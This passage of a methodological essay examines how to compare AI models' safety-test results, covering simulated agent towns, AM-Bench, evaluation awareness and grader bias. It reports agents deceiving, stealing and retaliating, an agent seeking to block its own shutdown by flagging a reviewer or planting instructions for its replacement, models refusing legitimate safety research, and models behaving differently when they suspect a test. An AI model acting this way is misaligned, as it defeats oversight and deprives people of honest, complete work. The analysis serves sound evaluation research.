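Roles or individual histories also seem to matter among agents running on the same model. Three agents in the mixed town ran on Gemini. Flora, the resource strategist, offended in 7.8% of its actions, Mira, the behaviour analyst, in 3.1%, and Anchor in 0.6%. Flora and Mira together committed 216 of the 237 violations. The role that accounted for most of the crime with Grok in the rebuilt town was fairly peaceful with Gemini. This suggests that the effect of a role depends on the model, although the two towns also differed in other ways.

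Claude's violation rate rose from 0 to 0.04% because of three violations by Kade. On day ten, after Flora had twice burned down its home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This is the best-controlled evidence that company affects an agent's behavior, because Kade had the same role and the same model in the Claude town and committed no violations there in 1,826 actions. But it is only one episode in 4,122 actions. If such episodes were equally common in both towns, Kade would still have had a 64% chance of having none in the Claude town.

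Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade's case looks more like retaliation. Nobody burned down its home in the Claude town, so we don't know how it would have reacted there. The platform can stage shocks, so researchers could have an outsider burn Kade's home in several Claude towns and see whether it retaliates. If it did, the provocation would be enough to explain its behaviour without a change in norms.

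Akkil and colleagues argue that offending rates depend on the model rather than the role, because the same role, Kade, offended in 0.07% of its actions with Claude and 3.6% with Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed town and the Grok figure from the Grok-only town. Both the model and the surrounding agents changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Rotating models across roles

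In the mixed town, each role belonged to one model throughout, so an agent's role and model could not be told apart as causes. Rotation solves this by running the town several times and giving each role to a different model each time. With three roles and three models, it works as follows:

1. Give each role to one model and run the town.
2. Move every model on to the next role, keep everything else the same and run the town again.
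3. Repeat until every model has had every role.
4. Average each model's results over all the runs.

In this invented example, the mediator's role leads to 20 crimes, the trader's to 8 and the historian's to 2. The Alder model adds no crimes to these counts, Rowan adds 3 and Larch adds 6. The table shows which model has each role and how many crimes the agent commits.

| Run | Mediator | Trader | Historian |
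|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder, 20 | Rowan, 11 | Larch, 8 |
| 2 | Larch, 26 | Alder, 8 | Rowan, 5 |
| 3 | Rowan, 23 | Larch, 14 | Alder, 2 |

Over all three runs, Alder averages 10 crimes, Rowan 13 and Larch 16. This is the correct order, because each model has had each role once and the roles therefore add the same amount to every average. In run 1 alone, Alder appears to be the most violent model and Larch the least.

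The averages separate model from role cleanly only because the example has no randomness or interaction effects. If one model turned violent only as the mediator, its average would not show it. Detecting this requires running each arrangement several times. The order of rotation also matters when agents interact. In the table, whenever Alder is the mediator, Rowan is the trader, so Alder never plays the mediator opposite a trader run by Larch. Using all six arrangements would balance this but would take twice as many runs.

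In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated social networks using five open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters and personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each network had 20, 30 or 40 agents, divided equally among two, three or four models. The prompts never named the model. Over 214 simulations, Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the models between groups of personas and counted the comments each agent's posts received.

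The model explained more of the variance in comments per post than the persona did, and the gap widened as they added models.

| Models in the network | Simulations | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Much of the effect came from two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. With the same persona, agents received 11.5 comments per post when they ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Mistral's Magistral-Small. Rotating the personas among the models rules out the explanation that gpt-oss happened to get the most interesting ones.

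Part of the effect reflects post length, since gpt-oss wrote longer posts. Adjusting for length roughly halved its lead in the four-model networks. Post length was part of the model's behavior, so it isn't a confound here, but the adjustment helps explain why its posts were popular.

Agents that post more usually get more comments, so Roytburg and Ippolito divided comments by posts and temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting once those agents exceeded their share of posts. When they removed this limit in a test, GLM-4 wrote at least 74% of the posts, and in a three-model network gpt-oss went from receiving 27% more comments than random mixing would predict to 52% fewer. As with the crime totals, the ranking depended on how active each model's agents were.

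The rise from 10% to 32% may be due to which models were included, rather than to models mattering more in a more varied society. All 24 four-model networks contained the same four models, including both gpt-oss and Magistral, whereas many two-model networks contained only one of them or neither. A line-up that always includes the most and least popular models will show a larger model effect, just as a wide range of ability did in the comparisons of harnesses.

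Arithmetic also accounts for some of the growth as models are added. In two-model networks, other models' agents commented on gpt-oss posts about 27% more than random mixing would predict. If the appeal of a gpt-oss post relative to other posts stayed constant, this excess would grow to about 40% with three models and 47% with four, because the share expected by chance shrinks. The observed figures were 48% and 93%, so something else contributed too. In four-model networks with other line-ups, the excess was 68% to 84%, which suggests that the choice of models explains some of the remaining growth but not all of it.

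These percentages apply to comments on posts by fairly small models, so we can't use them to work out how much of the crime in Emergence World was due to the model. The same method would also work there, with eight or twelve roles instead of ten so that they divide evenly among four models. Four rotations would then give every model a turn in every role.

Rotating models in mixed towns measures how a model behaves alongside other models. Researchers still need single-model towns to find out what a whole population of one model does. They could measure how neighbours affect an agent by keeping its role and model fixed while changing the neighbours' models.

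### How many towns to run and what they cost

The rebuilt towns give a rough idea of how many repeats a comparison needs. In the two sets of five, the average was about 53 crimes per town and the standard deviation between towns with the same rules was about 40. The number of towns per model needed for 80% power is roughly

R = 15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)²

Detecting a difference between two models would take about 35 towns per model if one commits half as many crimes as the other. It would take about 9 if one commits none, or fewer if that model's towns varied less. A modest number of repeats could confirm the very large differences in Emergence World, but ranking two violent models would take far more.

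Running both models with the same random seed is unlikely to reduce these numbers much, because the paired towns in the study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues shared a seed and still differed widely in both directions.

These comparisons can take considerable time and computing. Each town in Emergence World runs for 15 days of real time, though several can run at once. Running four rotations of a mixed town and four single-model towns five times each would make 40 towns and take 600 town-days, compared with 75 for the five published runs. Roytburg and Ippolito used about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 16 per simulation, and their networks ran for only 100 steps.

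A smaller simulation can be repeated more times. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used fewer tools and shorter runs, and completed 79 main runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports confidence intervals across 30 runs of a simulated discussion forum with different seeds, and criticises earlier work for relying on a single run. But repeats of the same town can only support claims about that town. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of opinions in groups of agents, makes this point about its own data, in which runs with the same seed share agents and networks. It treats its statistical tests as a check of consistency within the experiment and doesn't generalise from them. The same caution applies to the four-model networks of Roytburg and Ippolito, which used only two seeds. To support a general claim about a model, researchers should run some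 of the repeats with new roles and a different town.

Shortening the run saves the most money, but it changes what researchers can observe. Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, so researchers may learn more about early differences from three five-day towns than from one 15-day town. But in five-day runs they would not have seen Kade's retaliation on day ten or the Claude town's first suspected deceptions, which the labelling model flagged the same day. An audit later confirmed more deception in that town than in any other. One compromise is to run many short towns for each model and let a few, chosen at random before the start, continue for the full 15 days.

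## Comparing how often models act against instructions or norms

GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes in Emergence World, largely because they did little and died early. Safety tests of a single agent can mislead in the same way. A typical test gives the agent ordinary work and places an opportunity to break a rule in its files or emails, such as the chance to hide a message that recommends switching the agent off. The result is the percentage of trials in which the agent takes the opportunity. This percentage depends partly on the model's ability, because an agent that never opens the message can't decide to hide it. Readers often treat the percentage as a measure of only the model's *propensity*, which is how readily it behaves in some way when it has the opportunity.

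### Reaching an opportunity and taking it

The overall rate is the share of trials that reach the opportunity, multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour in those trials. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Reaches the opportunity | Misbehaves once there | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |

A has the higher overall rate, but B is two and a half times as likely as A to misbehave when it has the chance. A company that will use the models as they are needs the overall rates, while someone worried about a more capable successor to B needs the middle column. If that successor reached the opportunity as often as A does and misbehaved in 25% of those trials, as B does, its overall rate would be 22.5%.

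The middle column is also misleading, because the trials in which a model reaches the opportunity are a selected group. Suppose that the opportunity is easy to find in 30 of 100 trials, and B finds only those. A finds the same 30 and another 60 that are harder to find. If A misbehaves in 25% of the easy trials and 2.5% of the harder ones, it commits 7.5 + 1.5 = 9 violations in 90 trials, which is the 10% in the table. Yet the two models are equally likely to misbehave in the 30 trials where both find the opportunity.

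Researchers can avoid this by comparing models only on scenarios that all of them reliably reach. They can also start every trial with the opportunity already in the agent's context, although each agent then continues from a history it didn't write. To measure ability separately, they can give the agent a harmless version of the task and ask it to report any such opportunity it finds.

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough version of this comparison. It tested ten models on 35 workplace scenarios, with 25 trials per scenario. In one scenario, an agent at an insurance company learns that a claims adjuster wants it shut down. The agent is also reviewing that adjuster's expense claims, which it could flag as suspicious without good reason. Another model judged whether each agent misbehaved and whether its written reasoning showed it had noticed the opportunity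 to misbehave. The last two columns leave out trials the judge found ambiguous.

| Model | Misbehaved, all trials | Noticed the opportunity | Misbehaved, among those that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 80.7% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 44.6% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 77.7% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 96.0% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 99.0% | 62% |

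GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini are less than 2 points apart over all trials, but 11 points apart in trials where they noticed the opportunity. The smaller model often missed the opportunity, which keeps its overall rate down. DeepSeek-R1's rate is also higher than Grok's when only trials where the model noticed are counted, reversing their overall order, but ambiguous trials could undo this. The judge found 7.2% of DeepSeek's trials ambiguous, and if DeepSeek noticed the opportunity and behaved well in all of them, its rate would fall to 36%, just below Grok's.

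These rates depend on what the models wrote down. A model that notices an opportunity without mentioning it counts as not having noticed, which could inflate the rate for GPT-5.4 mini. About a quarter of that model's violations came in trials where the judge found no sign that it had noticed the opportunity. Either its written reasoning left this out or it broke a rule without realizing it.

Lack of ability can also make a model break rules more often. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review transcripts for *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. An agent broke the rules if it recommended releasing a model despite evidence of reward hacking. Llama 3.3 70B did so in almost 100% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. But many models had not read all the transcripts, so a high rate may reflect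 careless work rather than a willingness to conceal problems.

### Refusals and repeated attempts

A refusal also removes the opportunity to misbehave later in the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused the work, while the other two rarely did.

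Four results of zero are therefore not equally informative. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3%. If it refuses in 60 of those trials, it had only 40 opportunities to misbehave, and the limit rises to about 7%. A comparison should report refusals separately, especially since refusing to help with legitimate safety research may itself be a problem.

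Refusals can also change how many attempts each model gets. In these tests, another model played the user and could rewind the conversation after a refusal or a remark about being tested, so a model that refuses more may go through more versions of the same conversation. A model with a 5% chance of misbehaving in each version would have a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, chance of misbehaving at least once in four versions. Souly and colleagues handle this by reporting the last version, the average over all versions and whether the behaviour occurred in any of them. For comparing models, the average is safer than the "any version" figure, which favours models that go through fewer versions.

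### What a gap of 62 points supports

In AM-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about two trials out of 875. The uncertainty in this gap depends mainly on the number of scenarios, 35, because trials of the same scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. Gemini's rate ranged from 4% to at least 96% within the legal scenarios alone. The standard error would be largest if Gemini always misbehaved in some scenarios and never in the rest. It would then be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 35), or about 8 points, giving a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 46 to 78 points.

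Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference. Sonnet 4.6 noticed the opportunity to misbehave in nearly every trial, so a failure to notice it doesn't plausibly explain the difference either. The result supports the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro was far more likely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 to misbehave in this kind of scenario, with these prompts and tools.

The evidence about differences between families is weaker. Gemini 3 Flash had the second-highest rate of the ten models, at 54.6%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. If family had no influence, the two Gemini models would take the top two places by chance one time in 45, but that figure overstates the evidence because nobody had singled out Gemini beforehand. The Claude and GPT rates overlap, since GPT-5.5 (4.2%) falls between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 (7.0%). Rates also change quickly between versions. They fell by two-thirds from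 GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is a poor guide to Gemini 4's.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the AM-Bench scenarios with neither a threat to the agent nor information about an opportunity. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell to 0.3%, so the gap does not mean that Gemini misbehaves in most office work. To estimate how often users would see such behaviour, researchers would also need to know how often real work resembles the full scenarios. If one task in 10,000 did, a rate of 62% would produce about six violations per 100,000 tasks.

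### Comparing responses to a change

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers can learn more from how a model's behaviour changes between conditions than from how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose one model interferes with its own shutdown less often than another. It may be less inclined to keep itself running, or less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Comparing each model's behaviour with and without the threat, while keeping everything else the same, helps to distinguish them.

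Their experiment covers 23 models, 11 environments and 628,653 trials. It varies 12 factors independently of one another, including whether the agent faces replacement, whether its goals conflict with the company's, whether a person will review its actions, and how much irrelevant material it has to read. Because the settings are random, a regression can estimate the effect of each one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = bₘₑ + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

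p is the probability that model m does something unsanctioned in environment e. F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, and c₁ to c₁₂ are their effects. Each pairing of a model with an environment has its own intercept, bₘₑ, which absorbs whatever makes that model's rate generally high or low there, such as failing to read the files. The factor effects therefore come from comparing each model with itself under different settings.

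The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of misbehaviour, so each effect multiplies those odds. A change from 1% to 2% and one from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, though the first is 1 percentage point and the second is 17. The table shows why the scale matters, using AM-Bench's rates of misbehaviour when the agent knows of an opportunity, without and with a threat to the agent.

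| Model | No threat | Threat | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 7.0% | +5.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 62.1% | +27.6 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.4% | 33.1% | +14.7 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.2% | 36.3% | +5.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1% | 14.3% | −3.8 | 0.8 |

Under threat, the rates for Sonnet 4.5 and Grok both rise by 5.1 points, but the odds nearly quadruple for Sonnet 4.5 and barely change for Grok. Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate in the table and the largest relative response to a threat, so ranking models by raw rate can give a different order from ranking them by response to threats. These odds ratios come from totals over all 35 scenarios, and a regression with an intercept for each scenario would give somewhat different ones.

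Comparing changes doesn't remove every effect of differences in ability, because an agent that misses the email about its replacement can't react to it. The comparison also requires some misbehaviour to measure. GPT-5 did nothing unsanctioned in 10 of the 11 environments, so nearly all the evidence on what influences GPT-5 comes from a single environment. Järviniemi and colleagues left six models out of one analysis because the data on them were inconclusive.

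Raw totals from the same experiment would rank the models misleadingly, because the researchers ran more trials where they expected to learn more, which gave each model a different mix of environments. OpenAI's o1 misbehaved in 38% of its trials and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 28%, but when every environment counts equally, o1 averages 19% and Haiku 22%. Much of o1's total comes from the transcript-review environment, which accounts for over a fifth of its trials but only 7% of Haiku's.

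Across models, the largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the company's, and instructing it either to avoid unwanted actions or to act independently. More irrelevant material increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. This is better evidence of a family pattern than most, because it covers eight Claude models and three each from Meta and Google. A test with more irrelevant material would therefore make Claude look worse relative to Llama.

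### When caution counts as a violation

More capable models seemed to respond more strongly to conflicts between their goals and the company's, but much of this effect came from one environment. In it, a user asks the agent to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned behavior. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to send it in 59% of trials and Sonnet 4.5 in 53%, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2 and none for GPT-5. The Claude models often asked the user for confirmation first. An employer might find that sensible or be annoyed at missing the deadline.

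When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four environments where the violation was most debatable, goal conflicts had a much smaller effect on the more capable models. A high rate in the original data can therefore mean that a model is more cautious than the test allows, nearly the opposite of what a reader would assume.

Developers also train their models to different standards. Anthropic describes a study that gave models over 300,000 scenarios in which they had to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. If one developer trains its models to put the user's instructions first and another trains them to check before doing anything consequential, a single scoring rule will count one model's intended behaviour as a violation. Researchers should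 state which rule the agent broke and whether it had been told about that rule. They can then report breaches of explicit instructions separately from breaches of norms that reasonable people dispute.

### Scenarios tuned on one model

Test designers often have to revise a scenario many times before any model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments. Revising this way is reasonable if the aim is to show that a failure can happen, but it can bias a comparison against whichever model the designers tested while revising.

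Some of the bias comes from luck. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of misbehaving in any trial, whichever version of a scenario is used. A researcher tests the first model on 20 versions, with 20 trials each, and keeps the version where it misbehaves most often. On average, the first model will have misbehaved in about 16% of the trials of that version. The second model, which the researcher tests only on the chosen version, will average 5%.

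New trials of the chosen version would bring the first model's rate back to 5%. They wouldn't help if the versions really differed in their effect, because the researcher would then have found a wording that the first model is unusually susceptible to. The second model may be just as susceptible to other wordings that nobody looked for. Researchers can reduce this bias by developing scenarios on several models, or by testing on new scenarios not adjusted to any model.

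Järviniemi and colleagues chose models at random while revising their environments, and tried each revision on random combinations of the factors. This makes the models more comparable but doesn't make the scenarios typical of real work. The final experiment also had more trials under conditions likely to provoke misbehaviour than under other conditions. For example, 75% of trials involved a goal conflict.

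The refusals that Souly and colleagues recorded may partly reflect such tuning. They designed the safety research tasks to provoke unusual behaviour, based on earlier conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and a previous version of the Opus 4.5 preview. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview then refused most often. Both also refused some ordinary research tasks, and the researchers came across two refusals by Sonnet 4.5 in their own work, so the behaviour is real. But the tests don't establish how much more often these models refuse than GPT-5, because nobody searched as hard for topics that GPT-5 would refuse.

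A model that writes the scenarios can introduce a similar bias. In Wang and colleagues' study of "toxic proactivity", Gemini 3 Flash generated the scenarios, simulated the environment, and had the highest misbehaviour rate of the models tested. It may be more prone to this behaviour, as AM-Bench also suggests, or it may respond more strongly to scenarios written in its own style. Generating half the scenarios with another model would show whether its high rate depends on which model wrote them.

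### Harnesses that raise one model's score and lower another's

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores measured without a harness still hold inside one. Gringras ran six models in four set-ups and scored 60,112 responses. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users to please them. In the first set-up, the model answered directly. The others were a ReAct loop, a pair of agents in which one criticised the other's answer, and *map-reduce*, which splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers.

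Pooled over models and questions, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a critic. Both differences passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points, which Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce, which answers parts of a question in separate calls, lowered the rate by 7.3 points. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and those calls usually didn't receive the answer options, so much of the drop may come from the altered question rather than from less safe behaviour.

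Averages can hide opposite effects on individual models. The critic raised Llama 4's score by 3.8 points but lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral Large 2's by 3.9 each. The clearest example is on the sycophancy questions, where map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These interactions can change a ranking. Across all questions, Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by 18 points when both answered directly, but by less than 2 in map-reduce. Llama 4 ranked last among the five models that answered every type of question directly, but second in map-reduce. A developer who chose Opus 4.6 over Llama 4 for its direct scores would get little of that advantage in a map-reduce harness.

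The experiment mostly measured answers to questions, not actions by agents with access to files or email, so it can't show that a harness would change rates of sabotage or deception by similar amounts. But it does show that an equivalence test pooled over models provides little information about any one of them. A safety comparison should therefore use the harness in which the models will run.

Comparisons may also need to account for reasoning effort. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in their tasks slightly more often at higher reasoning effort, but the size of the effect differed substantially between models. The gap between two models at one effort level may therefore be larger or smaller at another.

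### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. If it recognises a share q of its trials, its measured rate is

measured rate = q × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of the trials they recognise as tests and in 20% of the trials they don't. The first model recognises 10% of its trials as tests, and the second recognises 80%. Their measured rates of misbehaviour are then 18.2% and 5.6%, although they would misbehave equally often in real use if neither suspected a test.

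Models differ in how often they mention being tested. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, the Opus 4.5 preview raised the possibility in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its figure isn't comparable with the other two. In a sample of transcripts from the larger study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 suspected or considered a test in 46%, Opus 4.5 in 30% and the older Opus 4.1 in 9%. The few apparent cases among other developers' models turned out to be false alarms or ambiguous. That comparison covered only models whose reasoning was visible, with about 110 transcripts for each non-Claude model.

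Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one environment where the agent handles a company's email, Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 96% of the transcripts examined, yet acted against the rules in 89% of all its trials, so nearly all its violations must have come in trials where it had voiced suspicion. Opus 4.5 voiced suspicion in 69% and broke the rules in only 6%. A model that believes a scenario is fictional may see no harm in playing along. A transcript published with AM-Bench shows Gemini 3.1 Pro remarking that the scenario might be a test, then planting its own instructions for the system due to replace it.

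Experiments that increase or reduce a model's recognition that it is being tested also give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which such changes affected safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. No single correction can therefore make two models' rates comparable.

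Discarding the trials in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. The remaining trials are also a selected group, probably the more realistic or less extreme scenarios, and they still include any in which the model recognised the test without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

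*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests is compatible with several underlying dispositions, including some that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply fully when a prompt openly announced an evaluation and less reliably when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such a model is possible, but not that commercial models are like this. Tests are still useful for finding violations and measuring behaviour under stated conditions.

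More realistic tests reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues modelled their test environment on Claude Code and checked whether models could tell its transcripts from real ones. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was unusually sensitive. This matters less if the same work would also make them suspicious in real use. To compare models, researchers can run each one on a realistic and an obviously artificial version of the same scenario. If one model's violation rate differs far more between the two versions than other models' rates do, its result in an ordinary test is a less reliable guide to its behaviour in real use.

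### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI said the aim was to understand "model propensities for harmful action", according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often.

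The results don't favour either developer overall. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, rates o3 above Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but the other three OpenAI models below comparable Claude models. Testing Claude against only o3 would therefore have favoured OpenAI, while testing it against only GPT-4o would have favoured Anthropic. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* similarly reports that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming.

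The models' ranking also depended on the behaviour tested. ETCentric lists o4-mini among the models that resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, yet Techzine names it among those more willing to help with misuse. A single safety score averaged across both behaviours would hide this difference and would depend on how many tests of each kind the designers included.

Testing each other's models lets two companies check for biases that neither could rule out alone. A developer's tests may favor its own models if it trained them on similar situations, or make them look worse if it tuned the tests until those models failed. If both companies' tests rank the models in the same order, neither bias is likely to explain the ranking. This check works only if each company also runs its tests on its own models under the same conditions. The companies switched off some safeguards for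 the exercise, so the results describe the underlying models more than the products customers used.

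## Graders that treat model families differently

Many of the misbehaviour rates in safety tests come from a grader, usually another language model, that reads what an agent did and decides whether it broke a rule. Graders miss some real violations and flag some innocent behaviour. If a grader makes these mistakes more often with one model than with another, the models' scores will differ even if their behaviour doesn't. The rate it reports is

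observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent trials that it flags. Suppose two models each break a rule in 10% of trials, and the grader catches 90% of the violations by either model. It wrongly flags 2% of the first model's innocent trials and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second model often discusses breaking a rule before deciding to follow it. The observed rates are

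first model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

second model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18.0%

More trials would only narrow the interval around this false gap. False positives matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. At a true rate of 1%, the same grader would give rates of 2.9% and 10.8%, and most of its flags would be wrong.

Grading errors that affect both models equally distort the comparison less. If a grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% for both models, the observed gap would be 88% of the true gap, and the models would stay in the same order.

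### Checking deception flags in Emergence World

Agents in Emergence World's simulated towns committed crimes through dedicated tools, which made the crimes easy to count. Lying had no such tool, so Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions, in batches of 50, and flag deception. They then checked every flag against the credit ledger, the voting records and other logs.

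| Town | Flags | Confirmed | Declared experiments | False | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most of the confirmed cases, an agent begged others for credits and claimed to have none, although the ledger showed that it had some. In the declared experiments, Claude agents registered a test in advance, then spread false claims to see how the town would react. Whether those experiments count as deception depends on the definition.

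The grader sometimes labeled true accusations as fabrications. In the Gemini town, it flagged an agent's complaint that another had stolen five credits and committed arson, though both crimes were in the logs. Agents in a violent town have more real crimes to report, so this error inflates the count of fabrications there. It could hardly occur in the Claude town, which had no crimes. In the mixed town, the grader flagged four statements in which Claude agents openly offered credits for votes, which is misconduct but not lying.

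Of the 70,489 actions, 14 (0.02%) were confirmed false positives. Confirmed lies were so rare that, excluding the experiments, these 14 made up about a quarter of the flags that the logs could confirm or refute.

The audit did not change the order of the towns, but it doubled the ratio of the Claude count to the Gemini count, from 1.8 (29 to 16) to 3.6 (18 to 5). Some of that increase may come from the audit itself. The Claude agents lied mostly about credits, which can be checked against the ledger, while eight of the Gemini town's 16 flags concerned stories that no log could confirm or refute. If all eight were lies, the Gemini count would be 13. The Claude flags also come from only about six episodes, because the same plea to five agents counts as five flags.

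Missed cases matter as much as false flags. Suppose two towns each contain 20 lies, and the grader catches 18 in one and 5 in the other. An audit of the flags would find them all correct, but the first town would still look far more dishonest. Akkil and colleagues checked only flagged actions for deception, so they can't rule out a difference in missed cases, and they describe their counts as lower bounds.

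The grader may have missed more in some towns than in others. It was a Gemini model, and another Gemini model ran one of the towns it graded. Failed requests left up to 200 actions ungraded in each of the Claude and Grok towns, compared with 50 in the Gemini town. The grader also saw only the first 300 characters of each action's details, which probably hid more from it when agents wrote long messages.

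Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would help, but it is inefficient for rare behaviour. Even if a sample of 1,000 contained no lies, a town with 14,000 actions could still contain about 40. A more efficient method would be to find every message in which an agent claims to have no credits, flagged or not, and compare it with the ledger.

### Findings that depend on the scoring method

Gringras, who compared safety scores across harnesses, had to decide which of 11,622 replies were refusals. An earlier version of the paper used a classifier that searched for typical refusal phrases. The current version uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, as the preregistration specified. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

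Keeping the keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. DeepSeek's score showed a 14.2-point drop with keywords but a 3.6-point rise with the judge. The apparent rate at which information leaked into a harness's separate calls was 39.3% with keywords and 4.4% with the judge. Only the reduction in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce stayed about the same, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge. Gringras attributes the errors to long agentic reasoning, which the keyword method misclassified as partial compliance. Such a method treats models differently whenever some write more than others.

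A model judge can also treat model families differently. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked a sample of Gemini's verdicts, it disagreed with 4.6% of those on other models' replies and 8.4% of those on its own. Opus may have judged itself by a different standard, or its replies may have been harder to classify.

A question's format can change results as much as the scoring method can. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the open-ended ones. Open-ended scores were about 5 points higher on social bias, 6 on truthfulness and 20 on sycophancy, but 9 points lower on general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of answers to the sycophancy questions that did not simply agree with the user.

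| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

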